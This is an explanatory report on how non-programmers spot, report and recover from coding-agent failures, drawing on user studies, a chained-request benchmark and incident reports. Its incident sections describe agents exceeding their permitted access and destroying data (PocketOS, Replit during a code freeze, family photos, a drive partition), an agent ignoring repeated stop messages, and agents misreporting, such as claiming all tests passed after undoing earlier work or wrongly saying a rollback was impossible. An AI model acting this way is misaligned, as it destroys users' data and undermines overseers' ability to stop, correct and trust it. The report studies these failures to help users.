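| I test or review the code carefully before using it | 4 | 4 | 4 | None |
| I run the code without checking it first | 2 | 2 | 2 | None |

The differences are fairly small. Skill group accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers about reprompting and about 8% in answers about letting the AI write the code. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the six statements about their experiences or the six about code quality. For example, all three groups tended to agree that AI-generated code sometimes looks correct but behaves incorrectly. The study was only large enough to detect medium or larger differences, so it may have missed smaller ones.

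The results on checking are harder to interpret because the groups gave similar answers about careful testing or review but different answers about how often they check code before using it. About 45% of professionals said "always", and non-developers were the only group in which anyone said "never". One explanation is that "test or review" covers both clicking through a page and reading its code, so a shop owner and an engineer could both agree with it while doing different things.

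Once the researchers accounted for how many hours a week people spent vibe coding, how long they had been doing it, and how much they coded without AI, skill group no longer predicted reprompting, giving up or checking. People who coded more without AI reprompted less and checked more often. This suggests that practice matters more than skill group. Non-developers may still be at a disadvantage, since a lack of coding practice is most of what makes someone a non-developer.

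These non-developers are also not quite the people this report is about. Only 46% said they never code without AI, so some of the others can probably write a little code. Most (78%) used ChatGPT, while 6% used Claude and 2% used Cursor, so many of the answers may be about code copied from a chat rather than code run by an agent. All of the answers are self-reported, and people may not remember how often they check or may be embarrassed to admit that they don't.

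### Guessing without evidence

Users often have some idea of what went wrong before they reprompt an agent. Shome and colleagues could observe these ideas forming because their 31 participants thought aloud while using Operator or Manus. Each participant had two of three 20-minute tasks: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. Participants varied in technical knowledge, so the study shows how newcomers to agents diagnose a failure, which is not always how people who can't read code would do it.

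When Operator froze, some participants blamed the website, while others blamed their own computer or themselves. If the site was blocking the agent as a suspected bot, only those who blamed the website were close to the truth. Participants had no way to tell which guess was right, which is another example of Ko's information barrier. Because the interviewer asked them what they thought was happening when progress stopped, some might have offered theories they would not have formed at home.

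Operator needed one participant to take over the browser, sign in to Google Slides and hand back control. The participant thought they were being asked to make the slides themselves, and complained, "you're throwing the job back at me". Anyone who believed that would look for the cause of the failure in the agent's abilities, even though it only needed them to sign in.

Some participants tried to recover by switching to tools that needed fewer logins, which can help even if the user has only a vague idea of what went wrong. Several preferred to start again because they did not expect the agent to make precise corrections. One had noticed that removing a block of text seemed to take longer than creating seven other slides. The study did not measure how often each approach worked.

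A wrong guess can do more harm when the user includes it in the next request. *Building Software by Rolling the Dice* (Chou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 20 videos about vibe coding; seven showed people at work and 13 gave opinions. One streamer had a race condition, a fault where the result depends on which of two operations finishes first, and suggested adding delays before the app wrote to its database. The usual remedy is a lock, which makes the second operation wait until the first finishes. If the pottery shop's double booking is a race condition, a delay could make it rarer without removing it. The owner's test with two phones might then pass, but the fault would return on a busy Saturday.

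Even a professional in the videos wrongly assumed that the agent could read the output of his terminal, the window where commands run. He asked it to debug an error without supplying that output, and the attempt failed. Chou and colleagues worked out why only by finding a later correction to the tool's documentation, which a shop owner would be unlikely to look for.

### Thirty-one error messages

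The streamer with the race condition, who had no formal training as a programmer, also used reprompting, sending Claude Code 31 prompts in a row over about an hour, each containing only an error message. Chou and colleagues saw this in the recording, so the account doesn't depend on anyone's memory. They don't report whether the last prompt solved the problem, and the account is hard for outsiders to check because they anonymised the video to protect the streamer.

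The streamer never opened a file in almost five hours. They sent 79 prompts, 43 of which contained copied error messages, and spent more than half of the session waiting for the agent. At one point the streamer envied senior developers for recognising a word like "kwargs" in an error message, whereas "I will be what is kwargs?" "Kwargs" is a common Python name for a set of labelled values passed to a function. A programmer might be able to tell from the message which values to check, but the streamer could only pass it on to the agent.

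Pasting an error is a sensible first move, because the message is exact, copying it takes seconds, and it usually worked for Karpathy. It is harder to know when to stop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent has an even chance of fixing half of all faults on each attempt, and can't fix the other half without information that the message doesn't contain. Each failed attempt then doubles the odds that the agent needs more information. Those odds are 2 to 1 after one failure, 8 to 1 (89%) after three, and 32 to 1 (97%) after five.

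Real attempts are less tidy because the agent may change the code each time. A new error message can mean that the agent fixed the first fault and uncovered another, or that it broke something else. But a user can compare two messages without understanding either. If the third message is identical to the first, she has good reason to try something other than pasting it again.

Chou and colleagues use "rolling the dice" for prompts that repeat an earlier aim without adding information. These made up about 40% of prompts for the 31-message streamer and one other streamer, and typically less than 20% for the rest. The second streamer was a professional programmer, but he was making a 3D game, which was partly outside his field, and he never looked at the code. He admitted that he didn't know enough about game engines to tell the agent what to do. Another professional programmer also often repeated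 an aim, but added a hypothesis or technical detail each time. This suggests that what matters is knowing something about the particular software. However, the comparison covers only seven streams, and people who stream may take more risks than usual to entertain an audience.

### What novices leave out

A user who has no error message to paste, or has pasted it too many times, can describe what she saw instead. *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding* (Geng, Shah and colleagues, 2025) compared how 19 computing students did this, nine from an introductory programming course and ten from an advanced software engineering course. After half an hour of training that included a demonstration, each student had an hour to build a personal budgeting app in Replit.

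Geng and colleagues sorted 377 student prompts by purpose. In 230 of them (61%), the student asked for help with a fault. The researchers classed these prompts as "low context" if they contained no error message, steps that led to the failure, reference to the code or other useful detail. One student wrote that the buttons appeared but did not work at all, and others wrote little more than that the problem was still there. On average, 29% of an introductory student's prompts were low context, compared with 8% of an advanced student's.

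Seven of the ten advanced students also pointed to the code in at least one prompt, for example by asking whether a certain line passed on the right data. One of the nine introductory students did so. People who don't write code can't match the advanced students in this, but they can describe the steps that led to a failure. The pottery shop's owner could write: "I booked the last place from two phones at the same moment. Both showed the thank-you message. The second booking should have failed." This description rules out many causes and gives the agent steps it can try itself.

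To write that message, she would have to think of trying two phones, and the students rarely ran such tests. They used their apps in ordinary ways 1,067 times and tried unusual or invalid input only 26 times. Geng and colleagues suggest that the apps were often too broken for anything beyond basic tests. This is plausible, because someone whose "add expense" button doesn't work has little reason to try entering a negative expense.

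An earlier study by Lucchetti and others, which Geng and colleagues cite, also found that programming students gave AI too little information. It attributed their weak prompts to missing vocabulary and missing context. These problems need different help. An owner who doesn't know the term "race condition" can describe two phones instead, but if she doesn't realise that the timing matters, she will leave it out even if she writes well.

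Students are an imperfect stand-in for people who can't code. Even the introductory group had some programming experience, their course required them to write tests, and four of the nine read some of the code. They would probably describe a technical fault better than a typical shop owner. But the budget app was an exercise, so they had no customers to question and no years of experience with how the work should go. A bookkeeper might notice a wrong total that a student would miss. A shop owner also has more than an hour and may have paying customers waiting.

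### Starting again

Four of the 19 students, two from each course, abandoned their first version and started again. Three wanted to simplify things for the AI after asking for too much or getting confusing results, and one of them decided to go "one task at a time". The fourth, in the advanced course, asked for a different software framework that seemed simpler. The study doesn't report whether the second versions had fewer faults. Students also returned to a checkpoint seven times in total, which, unlike starting again, keeps the work done before the checkpoint.

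Some people in Chou's videos kept the project and cleared the conversation. Two streamers felt that the model became "dumb" after long debugging, and others opened new sessions so that old messages would not influence new answers. One person also had to delete the project's old files, because they caused the AI to keep writing JavaScript after he had asked it to switch to Python. Two people in the opinion videos switched to another model when a fault persisted.

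Restarting is attractive because it requires no diagnosis, but it discards evidence of what went wrong. If the second booking page works, the owner won't know whether the first had a faulty check or a missing one, so she won't know what to test next time. If the agent misunderstood the words "eight places" and she repeats her request unchanged, the new page may well have the same fault. Some jobs also can't be restarted from their original state. A new session that tidies her orders folder starts with the files as the last session left them, with 31 still missing.

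### Asking for an explanation

The students rarely asked the AI to explain anything. Only 12 of their 377 prompts (3%) did so, while 230 asked for help with a fault. Perhaps they expected the explanations to be unhelpful, or had too little time in an hour to try to understand a program they would never see again.

The streamers asked more varied questions. The one who pasted 31 error messages also asked whether an error was important and whether it needed fixing. These are good questions for someone who can't read code, because many messages are warnings she can ignore and she can understand the answers, but she has to trust them. Another streamer read the agent's proposed fix and wondered aloud why that would be the issue. He had no way to settle his doubt, so we need separate evidence on whether explanations help such users.

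Professional developers rely less on the agent's account. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) observed 13 experienced developers and surveyed 99 others. Nine of the 13 reviewed every change their agents made. The closest cases to the shop owner's were three developers working outside their field, who let the agent take the lead on the code and did not necessarily read it. They still watched the agent's decisions closely, and two refused to let it install extra software. One used a debugger, a tool for pausing a program to see what it is doing. They could supervise the agent without reading every line because they knew which decisions to question.

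### What each strategy requires

Users can also ask a person. One vibe coder in the opinion videos Chou studied took security questions to professional developers, and several streamers got tips from viewers. Most people work without an audience, so they would need a friend who programs or the money to hire someone.

| Strategy | What the user has to know | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Pasting the error message | Where the message appears; whether it has changed since the last attempt | It may show where the program stopped, while the fault is elsewhere |
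| Describing the symptom | What she did, what happened and what should have happened | Several causes can produce the same symptom |
| Asking the agent to explain | What the agent can see; enough to question a doubtful answer | A false explanation can sound as good as a true one |
| Starting again | What was wrong with the first request; which changes a restart leaves in place | The fault may return, or disappear for an unknown reason |
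| Asking a person | Whom to ask, what to show them and which passwords to withhold | The helper may have to guess at the purpose of code that no one has read |

Shome and colleagues, Chou and colleagues, and Geng and colleagues do not report how often any of these strategies found a cause or led to a repair. Experiments on feedback measure only how much an agent improves once it learns that its result is wrong. The table's middle column can still help a user choose a strategy. Describing the symptom is the only one that requires mostly knowledge the shop owner already has, and a hired programmer would also ask for a good description first. It would not reveal a fault that has no symptom, such as a database that strangers can read.

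## How far does it help to tell the agent that the result is wrong?

The easiest response to a failure is to tell the agent about it and let it try again. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured how much this helps, using automatic tests in place of the user. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, contains 280 chains drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each chain is a series of 20 requests for changes to the same project.

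For each request, a language model wrote a description of the required behaviour, typically about 500 words, from tests that the project's developers had once added. The agent received this description in a new conversation, along with the project as it had left it after the previous request. It could write and run its own tests, and it submitted its work when it judged the work complete. A separate program then ran the developers' tests, including those for earlier requests. As in FeatureArc, the agent never saw the results, and the next request followed whether or not the work passed.

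Ten models attempted every chain eight times. A chain counted as complete if the project passed all the tests at the end. On average, agents completed 51% of chains, from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. In fewer than 40% of attempts, the agent got through all 20 requests without missing one or breaking something that had worked.

### From 95% of requests to 51% of chains

Cuadron and Gupta report that the same agents completed 95% of requests "taken one at a time" but only 66% to 84% of requests within chains. The 95% is close to the 93% to 97% that the models achieved on the developers' own code, where nothing earlier had gone wrong. A request within a chain seems to count as incomplete if any earlier feature is still broken afterwards. For example, if the pottery shop's agent breaks the cancellation button in its fifth job and adds gift vouchers correctly in its sixth,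 the sixth job would count as incomplete because customers still can't cancel.

Agents introduced a new failure in 4,787 of the paper's 55,545 requests, or 8.6%. If only new failures counted, agents would have completed about 91% of requests within chains, so much of the gap between 95% and the lower figures comes from old failures that nobody repaired.

Even small failure rates add up over a long series of requests. If an agent has an illustrative 4% chance of failing each request, and one failure doesn't affect the next, its chance of getting through 20 requests without a failure is:

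0.96<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.44

So an agent that is right 96% of the time would produce a flawless chain only 44% of the time. To reach 90%, it could fail only about one request in 200. The real failure rates were similar to the 4% in this example. Among chains with no failure so far, about 3% to 6% failed at each request, and this rate did not fall as the chain went on. When Cuadron and Gupta put each model's rate into this formula, it predicted the share of flawless chains to within three percentage points.

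These figures are averages over easy and hard tasks. On the first attempt, all ten models completed the same 16% of the chains and all ten failed to complete another 16%, so someone with simple requests could do much better than 44%.

The formula covers only the first failure. After that, the agent is building on a mistake and fails more often. In FeatureArc, three of the models attempted the same requests both on the developers' correct code and on the models' own code with an unnoticed mistake in it. They failed 6% to 14% of the requests on the correct code and 22% to 29% on the faulty code. When an agent's earlier work had passed the tests, every model did nearly as well on it as on human code, with a gap of less than four points. The shop's owner therefore has more reason to worry that nobody has checked the latest addition to her booking page than that an agent wrote the page.

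The most common first failure was that the agent broke something that already worked, usually a feature it had built for an earlier request. In one chain, two early requests were for text in a format without a colon, and Claude Fable 5 delivered it. The fourth request was only for a new function. While working on it, the agent ran the project's old tests and found two that still required the colon. It put the colon back, undoing part of its earlier work, and reported that all 87 tests passed.

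In Cuadron and Gupta's study, work that had passed a self-test failed the hidden tests almost as often (8.3% of the time) as work overall (8.6%). They also asked the models to review finished work, half of it wrong, and the models judged it correctly 53% of the time. Seven models accepted most of the wrong work, and the other three, all from OpenAI, rejected about half of the correct work.

### What one message achieves

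In the feedback experiment, whenever a request other than the last one failed, the agent got one chance to repair its work before the next request. It started a new conversation with the original description and a short message saying that external verification had failed and that it should fix the project. The message did not say what was wrong.

This raised average chain completion from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 point for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 22 points for Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3, and was statistically significant for seven of the ten models. After the agent repaired a mistake, the next request failed no more often than after work that was right from the start. This may be partly a selection effect, because the mistakes an agent can repair from so little information are probably the milder ones.

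The repairs also increased the share of chains in which the agent broke a working feature, by 3 to 9 percentage points for every model, although only four of these increases were clearly more than chance. The agent no longer had the conversation in which it wrote the code, so it had to work out what the code did before fixing it.

Cuadron and Gupta also tried other messages, and the results depend on whether the message came in the conversation where the agent had made the mistake or at the start of a new one.

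| What the agent learned | Same conversation: GPT-5.6, Kimi K3 | New conversation: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| "Verification failed", once | 30%, 29% of mistakes repaired | 17%, 13% |
| The same message, up to four times | 48%, 53% | 29%, 14% |
| The same message, up to eight times | 54%, 59% | Not tried |
| The names of the failing tests, once | 46%, 47% | 45%, 37% |

The two columns cover different models and mistakes, so they don't by themselves show that staying in the same conversation is better. But GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, also received test names in new conversations and repaired only 28% and 33% of their mistakes there. This is weak evidence for reporting a fault in the conversation where it arose. Some of the vibe coders in the previous section cleared the conversation to get better answers, but the benchmark doesn't suggest that this helps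 on its own. When three models continued from a faulty state in a new conversation without being told about the fault, they did no better on the next request.

Naming the failing tests worked much better than saying only that the result was wrong. In the same conversation, naming them once repaired about as many mistakes as sending the bare message three times. In new conversations, even four bare messages repaired fewer. A name such as "test_option_decorator" points the agent to the relevant part of the software, though it does not reveal what the test checks. Naming the tests also led agents to change more of the code, and these repairs broke a working feature 12% to 13% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for the bare message.

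### When the user is wrong

People who can't read code will sometimes report faults that don't exist. Cuadron and Gupta simulated this by rejecting correct work at random. In continuing conversations, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra nearly always changed something after a rejection, but the result still passed about 98% of the time. Rejecting 10% of correct results lowered chain completion by at most 2 points, but rejecting half of them erased most of the gain from accurate feedback.

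The paper concludes that a false alarm does little harm, but its results from new conversations are less reassuring. In those conversations, an unnecessary repair broke something between 3.5% and 11.4% of the time. When Claude Opus 5.5 received false alarms on half of its correct work, it completed 67% of chains, compared with 76% under accurate feedback and 69% with none. Some of these runs had not finished when the paper appeared, and each covered only 100 chains, so the size of the effect is uncertain. It seems sensible for an owner who only suspects a fault to ask the agent to check before changing anything, but the message in the experiment always told the agent to fix the work, so the results don't show whether this would be safer.

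### From hidden tests to a shop owner

No people took part in these experiments. The hidden tests reported every failure immediately, including those with no visible symptom, whereas the shop's owner might not hear about a broken cancellation button until three weeks later, after the agent has added four more features. Someone who notices only half of the failures would presumably gain less than the 8 points achieved with the tests.

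The tests were also more accurate than a person's impression, since the developers' own code had passed all of them, but they were sometimes too strict. An AI judge that reran doubtful cases attributed 795 of the 4,787 new failures to tests that contradicted the description or required more than it said. A user would not have considered all of these faults, so the benchmark probably makes agents look somewhat worse than they would in actual use.

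The agents also had unusually good instructions. A description entered the benchmark only if three models all rated it specific enough, whereas the owner might write "let customers cancel". But she can tell the agent much more than "verification failed", and she can answer questions.

### How corrections go in real sessions

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collects almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from more than 700 public projects. The developers had chosen to publish their logs, so they are early adopters, and they can read code. They corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, and interrupted it in another 4.5%.

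Most sessions still seem to have ended reasonably well. A language model that read the transcripts rated 87.5% of the sessions at 50 or more out of 100 for success. Frequent correction therefore looks like a normal part of working with an agent rather than a sign that the task will fail. However, the ratings don't measure whether the software kept working afterwards, and the data would not include sessions that developers abandoned and never published.

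Of all the code that agents produced, 59.4% ended up in the changes developers saved to their projects. In vibe coding sessions, which Baumann and colleagues define as those where the agent wrote at least 99% of the saved code, the figure was 65.0%. The agent may have done better work in these sessions, or the developers may have looked less closely. A security scan gives some support to the second explanation. It found about 3.8 times as many new vulnerabilities per saved line in vibe-coded changes as in code that people wrote themselves.

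None of this shows how often a correction works. Tang and colleagues come closer, because they recorded how each episode of misalignment ended where the log showed it. They took 5,785 of their sessions from an earlier release of SWE-chat.

| Ending | Share of visible resolutions |
|---|---|
| The agent fixed the problem after the developer objected | 91.5% |
| The developer took over | 5.5% |
| The agent corrected itself | 3.0% |

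The log showed a resolution in only 9.3% of episodes, so the 91.5% in the first row is not a success rate for complaints. In the other episodes, the developer may have accepted the fix without saying so, repaired the code by hand or given up. People also tend to write to an agent when something is still broken and say nothing when it works. The table does show that agents rarely fix a problem before somebody complains, at least among the problems that developers complained about.

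Some corrections did not last. Tang and colleagues describe agents that kept ignoring an instruction after the developer had repeated it several times. A session in which this happened was followed by another such session in the same project 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session in which it did not. Faulty code was also more likely after a session with faulty code, perhaps because the original fault was still there or because some projects are harder.

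Developers took over most often when the agent had done more than they asked. Tang and colleagues suggest that clicking "undo" is easier than describing in words which changes to reverse. People who don't code can also undo changes if their product keeps checkpoints.

In an older study, *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) followed 19 professional developers as they used the Cursor agent on 33 open issues, such as bug reports and feature requests, in projects the developers had worked on before. They resolved about half of the issues. Developers who solved an issue in steps did better than those who handed it over all at once, and those who worked with the agent on its output did better than those who simply accepted or rejected it.

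People chose their own approach, and Kumar and colleagues warn against generalising from so few cases. An issue that is easy to divide may also be easy to solve, and developers who know the code well may find it easier to give useful feedback. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its success rate is a poor guide to current products. The finding about working in steps is less likely to be out of date, because it fits the benchmark's evidence that an unnoticed mistake makes the next request harder.

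### What to report

The owner can't name a failing test, but she can give the agent the facts that a test contains, as in her message about booking from two phones. If she cancels a booking and the place doesn't become free, her report would have the same three parts:

- **Steps to reproduce:** "I booked the last place in Saturday's class on my phone, then pressed 'cancel' in the confirmation email."
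- **Expected result:** "The class should show one free place again."
- **Observed result:** "The page said the booking was cancelled, but the class still shows as full."

The agent can repeat the steps after its repair to check whether the failure is gone. The expected result can also correct a misunderstanding about what the user wanted.

Cuadron and Gupta tested only the general idea that a specific fact helps more than a bare rejection. They did not test whether a description in everyday language works as well as a test's name. It could work better, because it says what should have happened, or worse, because it gives no link to the code. An experiment could settle this by having non-experts use a faulty app and write reports on it, then giving agents those reports, the test names or a bare rejection.

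The best-supported advice is to report a mistake before the agent builds on it, which an owner can do by trying each feature before asking for the next. The comparison between correct and faulty code shows how much this helps. She should also try the older features again after a repair, since repairs sometimes broke them. Adding a line such as "customers must still get their confirmation email" might plausibly prevent some of this damage, but this is untested. She could also paste in her original request. The experiment included it in every new conversation, but never tested a message without it.

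### When to stop

A repair loop is a series of attempts to fix the same fault. It looks like the idle execution that people complain about on Reddit, except that the user keeps it going by reprompting. Each new message feels like little effort, and there is always a chance that the next one will work.

The experiment with repeated messages makes it possible to estimate that chance. GPT-5.6 repaired 30.0% of its mistakes after the first message and 38.1% after the second. The second message therefore fixed 8.1 of the remaining 70.0, or about 12%. The same calculation for the later messages gives:

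| Bare message | Chance of repairing a mistake that was still there: GPT-5.6 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 31% |
| Second | 12% | 16% |
| Third | 10% | 10% |
| Fourth | 6% | 8% |
| Fifth | 4% | 3% |
| Sixth to eighth | 2% to 5% each | 3% to 4% each |

The odds of a repair fall because the easy mistakes get fixed first. Failed repairs also took most of the effort. GPT-5.6 typically needed about 17 model calls to fix a mistake, but used about 78 on one it never fixed.

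Repeating that the result is wrong could be even less useful in new conversations. For GPT-6.1 Sol, three further messages raised the share of repaired mistakes only from 12.6% to 14.4%. The first message had already broken a working feature in 4.9% of cases. If later messages broke features about as often, each was more likely to break a working feature than to repair a mistake.

These figures support a rule against sending the same complaint twice. If the first report fails, the second should contain something new, such as the exact steps, a screenshot or a case that does work. Pasting the same error message a fifth time is unlikely to help, because the gains in the table level off well before then.

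The experiment with test names gave each mistake only one repair round, so how many informative reports to allow is a matter of judgement. Two is a reasonable limit if the symptom stays exactly the same. The owner should stop sooner if features that used to work begin to fail, or if each attempt affects something she can't undo, such as customers' payments or emails. A different symptom can justify another try.

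After stopping, she can return to a checkpoint and ask for a smaller part of the change, in line with what worked for the developers Kumar and colleagues watched. If she hires a programmer instead, the report she has already written is a good starting point.

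## When can a user stop an agent or undo what it did?

If the agent is still working when the pottery shop's owner notices a problem, she has to stop it before she can repair anything. Restoring a checkpoint can then bring back last week's booking page, but it can't unsend an email that sixty customers have read. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, published by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in November 2026, concludes that what people can stop or undo depends on the agent's set-up rather than on the model alone.

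### Four ways recovery fails

The researchers began with 3,754 records from two public collections of AI incidents, the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Incident Database. They kept 695 in which a system in real use had caused harm in its interaction with people, and sorted these into 12 failure modes, with some incidents belonging to several. A person was involved at each step in the 453 low-autonomy incidents. In the 242 high-autonomy incidents, the system took the lead, and people only delegated the task, approved proposals or watched. All 12 modes appeared at both levels. Many of the low-autonomy incidents involve chatbots and voice assistants, so the high-autonomy ones are a better comparison for the pottery shop.

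Four of the modes concern what happens once something has gone wrong.

| Mode | What fails | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected failure | Nobody notices the error before it affects later actions or other people | 114 | 38 | 152 |
| No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but nobody has time to stop it | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Failed intervention or handoff | Somebody tries to stop the system or take over, and the attempt doesn't work | 25 | 17 | 42 |
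| No effective repair | The people affected can't undo the action, correct the result or get a remedy | 22 | 20 | 42 |

These numbers count publicised incidents and are not failure rates. Journalists write about a company that lost its database, but not about a deletion somebody reversed in a minute. A failure that went unnoticed at first enters the collections only after somebody detects it, so 152 could be a tiny fraction of the real number. "No timely intervention" is concentrated at high autonomy, which fits the idea that agents finish important actions before anyone can react. But high-autonomy incidents also come mostly from recent years, when the products were different.

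The collections don't record whether anyone could undo the outcome, so the researchers relied on the linked press reports, which can mislead. Their high-autonomy example of an undetected failure is Lovable's backwards access check. They report it in more than 170 apps, but Khan found it in only one. Their low-autonomy example is a A$440,000 report with fabricated references that Deloitte delivered to an Australian government department. An academic outside the firm noticed the references after the report was published.

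### A nine-second deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single request to the company's cloud provider, Railway, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent, Cursor's running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when its credentials didn't match. It decided to solve this by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage. Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’* reports that it found the access key it needed in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the key for managing web addresses, and its founder, Jer Crane, said he had no idea that the key could also delete volumes.

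The deletion took about nine seconds. Someone watching the screen might have needed that long just to read the request, so this is a clear case of a user having no time to intervene. Some of Crane's customers could not find records for people who had come to collect a car.

More than 30 hours later, Crane wrote that Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. Railway then restored the data, "apparently in full", according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the company keeps extra copies at another site in case of hardware failure or natural disaster, and that the agent's request had made the ordinary backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. The Carnegie Mellon paper lists PocketOS's deleted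 backups among the obstacles to reversal, although Railway did restore the data.

Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said that his team finished the restoration 30 minutes after connecting with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). But Crane says he alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion and got a reply. Most of the 30 hours therefore seem to have been spent confirming that usable copies existed and reaching someone who could restore them. Crane is a software founder whose post about the incident drew millions of views, whereas the pottery shop's owner would probably have to fill in a support form.

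The incident also supports the paper's point about set-up better than most of its own examples. Railway's dashboard, the web page where people manage their storage, already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, so a person could undo a deletion there. Its API, the channel through which programs such as agents send it commands, deleted volumes at once and, as far as the customer could tell, irreversibly. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that deletions through the API now wait 48 hours too. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now also delays deleting backups. A non-expert who has tried the "undo" button on a website can't assume that it also covers what her agent does there.

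### Telling an agent to stop

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she approved. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness replaces older parts of a conversation with a shorter version to fit the model's input limit. Yue, quoted in Willison (2026), said her instruction to wait was lost during compaction.

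The agent began clearing the inbox. In the screenshots that Willison describes, Yue asked the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept going. Yue wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini, where she ended the process directly.

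Another user replied that the single word "stop" would have aborted the run, and that Yue should have sent it several times if several tasks were waiting (PC Gamer, 2026). If so, the product had a working stop command, but Yue, a specialist in AI safety, didn't find it in the three minutes when she needed it. PC Gamer finds it odd that she didn't try the word by itself and allows that the episode may not be real. But people do odd things when they panic, and Yue herself called it a "rookie mistake".

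"Stop" and "Stop don't do anything" can have such different effects because different parts of the agent may handle them. An ordinary message goes to the model as more text to process, perhaps only after the current tool call has finished. A stop command goes to the harness, which can end the loop without involving the model. Even then, a program the agent has already started may keep running. One command in Yue's screenshots carried the note "Keep looping until we clear everything old", which suggests that a single tool call could have kept removing messages by itself. Users may therefore need to check whether anything is still changing after they press "stop".

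People in the Carnegie Mellon incidents who regained control generally did so from outside the conversation, through a second device or an administrator. In one case, police entered a German man's flat and unplugged an Alexa that was playing music at full volume at two in the morning. If an agent runs on the owner's computer, the owner can similarly stop it by quitting the program or switching the computer off. Closing a laptop does not stop an agent that runs on a company's servers, so the owner would have to use the product's stop button or withdraw the agent's access to her email account. She could practise both on a harmless job before she needs them.

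A successful stop still leaves the job half done. If the agent was moving order files, some will be in the new subfolders and the rest where they were. Stopping also doesn't recall anything the agent has already sent out. An Australian telecommunications company's bot kept sending technicians out by mistake while staff tried to stop it, and those already on the road wasted a trip.

The Carnegie Mellon paper reports that the agent "irreversibly" deleted more than 200 of Yue's messages, but it is doubtful that the deletion was irreversible. The notes in the agent's commands describe moving mail to the trash, where it stays recoverable for 30 days, according to Google's *Delete or recover Gmail messages*. If the commands did what their notes described, Yue could have restored the messages that evening. Neither Willison nor PC Gamer reports whether she did.

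### Lost photographs, a lost drive and a lost database

Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop and delete temporary Office files. The agent deleted a folder with about 15 years of family photographs, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441*. Futurism quotes a screenshot in which the agent wrote that its script had deleted something it took to be separate and empty. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that the agent had used a system command that bypasses the Trash, and that the usual recovery tools failed. Apple's support staff then helped Davidov get the photographs back through iCloud.

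In another case, Google's Antigravity agent was clearing temporary files for one project when it deleted an entire drive partition, a section of a disk that the computer treats as a separate drive. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts at recovery largely failed, according to the Carnegie Mellon paper.

The two mistakes were much alike. The family's wedding photographs survived because Apple keeps deleted files for a while. Storing them in iCloud would not have been enough by itself, because iCloud is mainly a syncing service and normally copies deletions as well as new files. According to Apple's *Recover deleted files on iCloud.com*, users can recover deleted files for up to 30 days unless they have permanently removed them. If the family had noticed the loss after that, they might have been too late to recover the photographs.

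In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a company's live production database after the founder, Jason Lemkin, had declared a freeze on all changes. The agent itself reported the deletion and said it had acted without permission. Lemkin wrote on X at the time that the agent had told him a rollback (a return to an earlier saved state) was impossible. He tried one anyway and it worked.

Lemkin's agent was wrong about the rollback, and Railway's interface was wrong about PocketOS's backups. An agent's information about recovery comes only from its tools and training, and the company that stores the data may have copies that neither the agent nor the customer can see. A message that data is permanently lost is therefore weak evidence that it is, and a reason to contact that company quickly.

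### What each method can restore

The Carnegie Mellon paper argues that a product can't add undo after the fact, because reversing an action requires something that the action left intact. Each common undo method preserves something different.

A file checkpoint is a copy the harness makes before the agent changes anything. It can restore every file it covers, including deleted ones, in one step. But it may cover only the project's folder, or it may cover only changes made with the agent's own editing tool, in which case it misses files the agent deleted through a system command. The checkpoint also has to survive the accident, and in the junction incident the agent's script deleted most of the project's saved history along with the files.

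The service that stores a document, such as an online spreadsheet, keeps the document's version history, so a bookkeeper can return a spreadsheet to the way it was on Monday even if the agent has no checkpoints. Each file usually has its own history, so undoing a job that changed forty spreadsheets can mean restoring each one separately. Permanently deleting a file normally deletes its history too.

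A database backup saves all the records as they stood at one moment, and restoring it discards every change made since. Suppose the shop's database makes a backup at 2 am. At 3 pm the agent wrongly changes every booking for two people into a booking for one, and the owner notices at 6 pm. Customers make nine bookings between the backup and the mistake, and six more before she notices.

- Restoring the nightly backup repairs the old bookings but loses all 15 new ones.
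- Point-in-time recovery uses a log of every change to rebuild the database as it stood at 2:59 pm, so she loses only the last six.
- Restoring the old data as a separate copy, and moving only the damaged records back into the live database, loses none.

The third option is the best but the hardest for someone who can't write database commands. She would have to hire a programmer or ask an agent to work on the live bookings again. If her provider offers point-in-time recovery, it can be as easy as choosing a time, but the log covers only a limited period. *Database Application Disaster Recovery Made Easy*, DBOS's description of its own product, lists a limit of 24 hours for free users.

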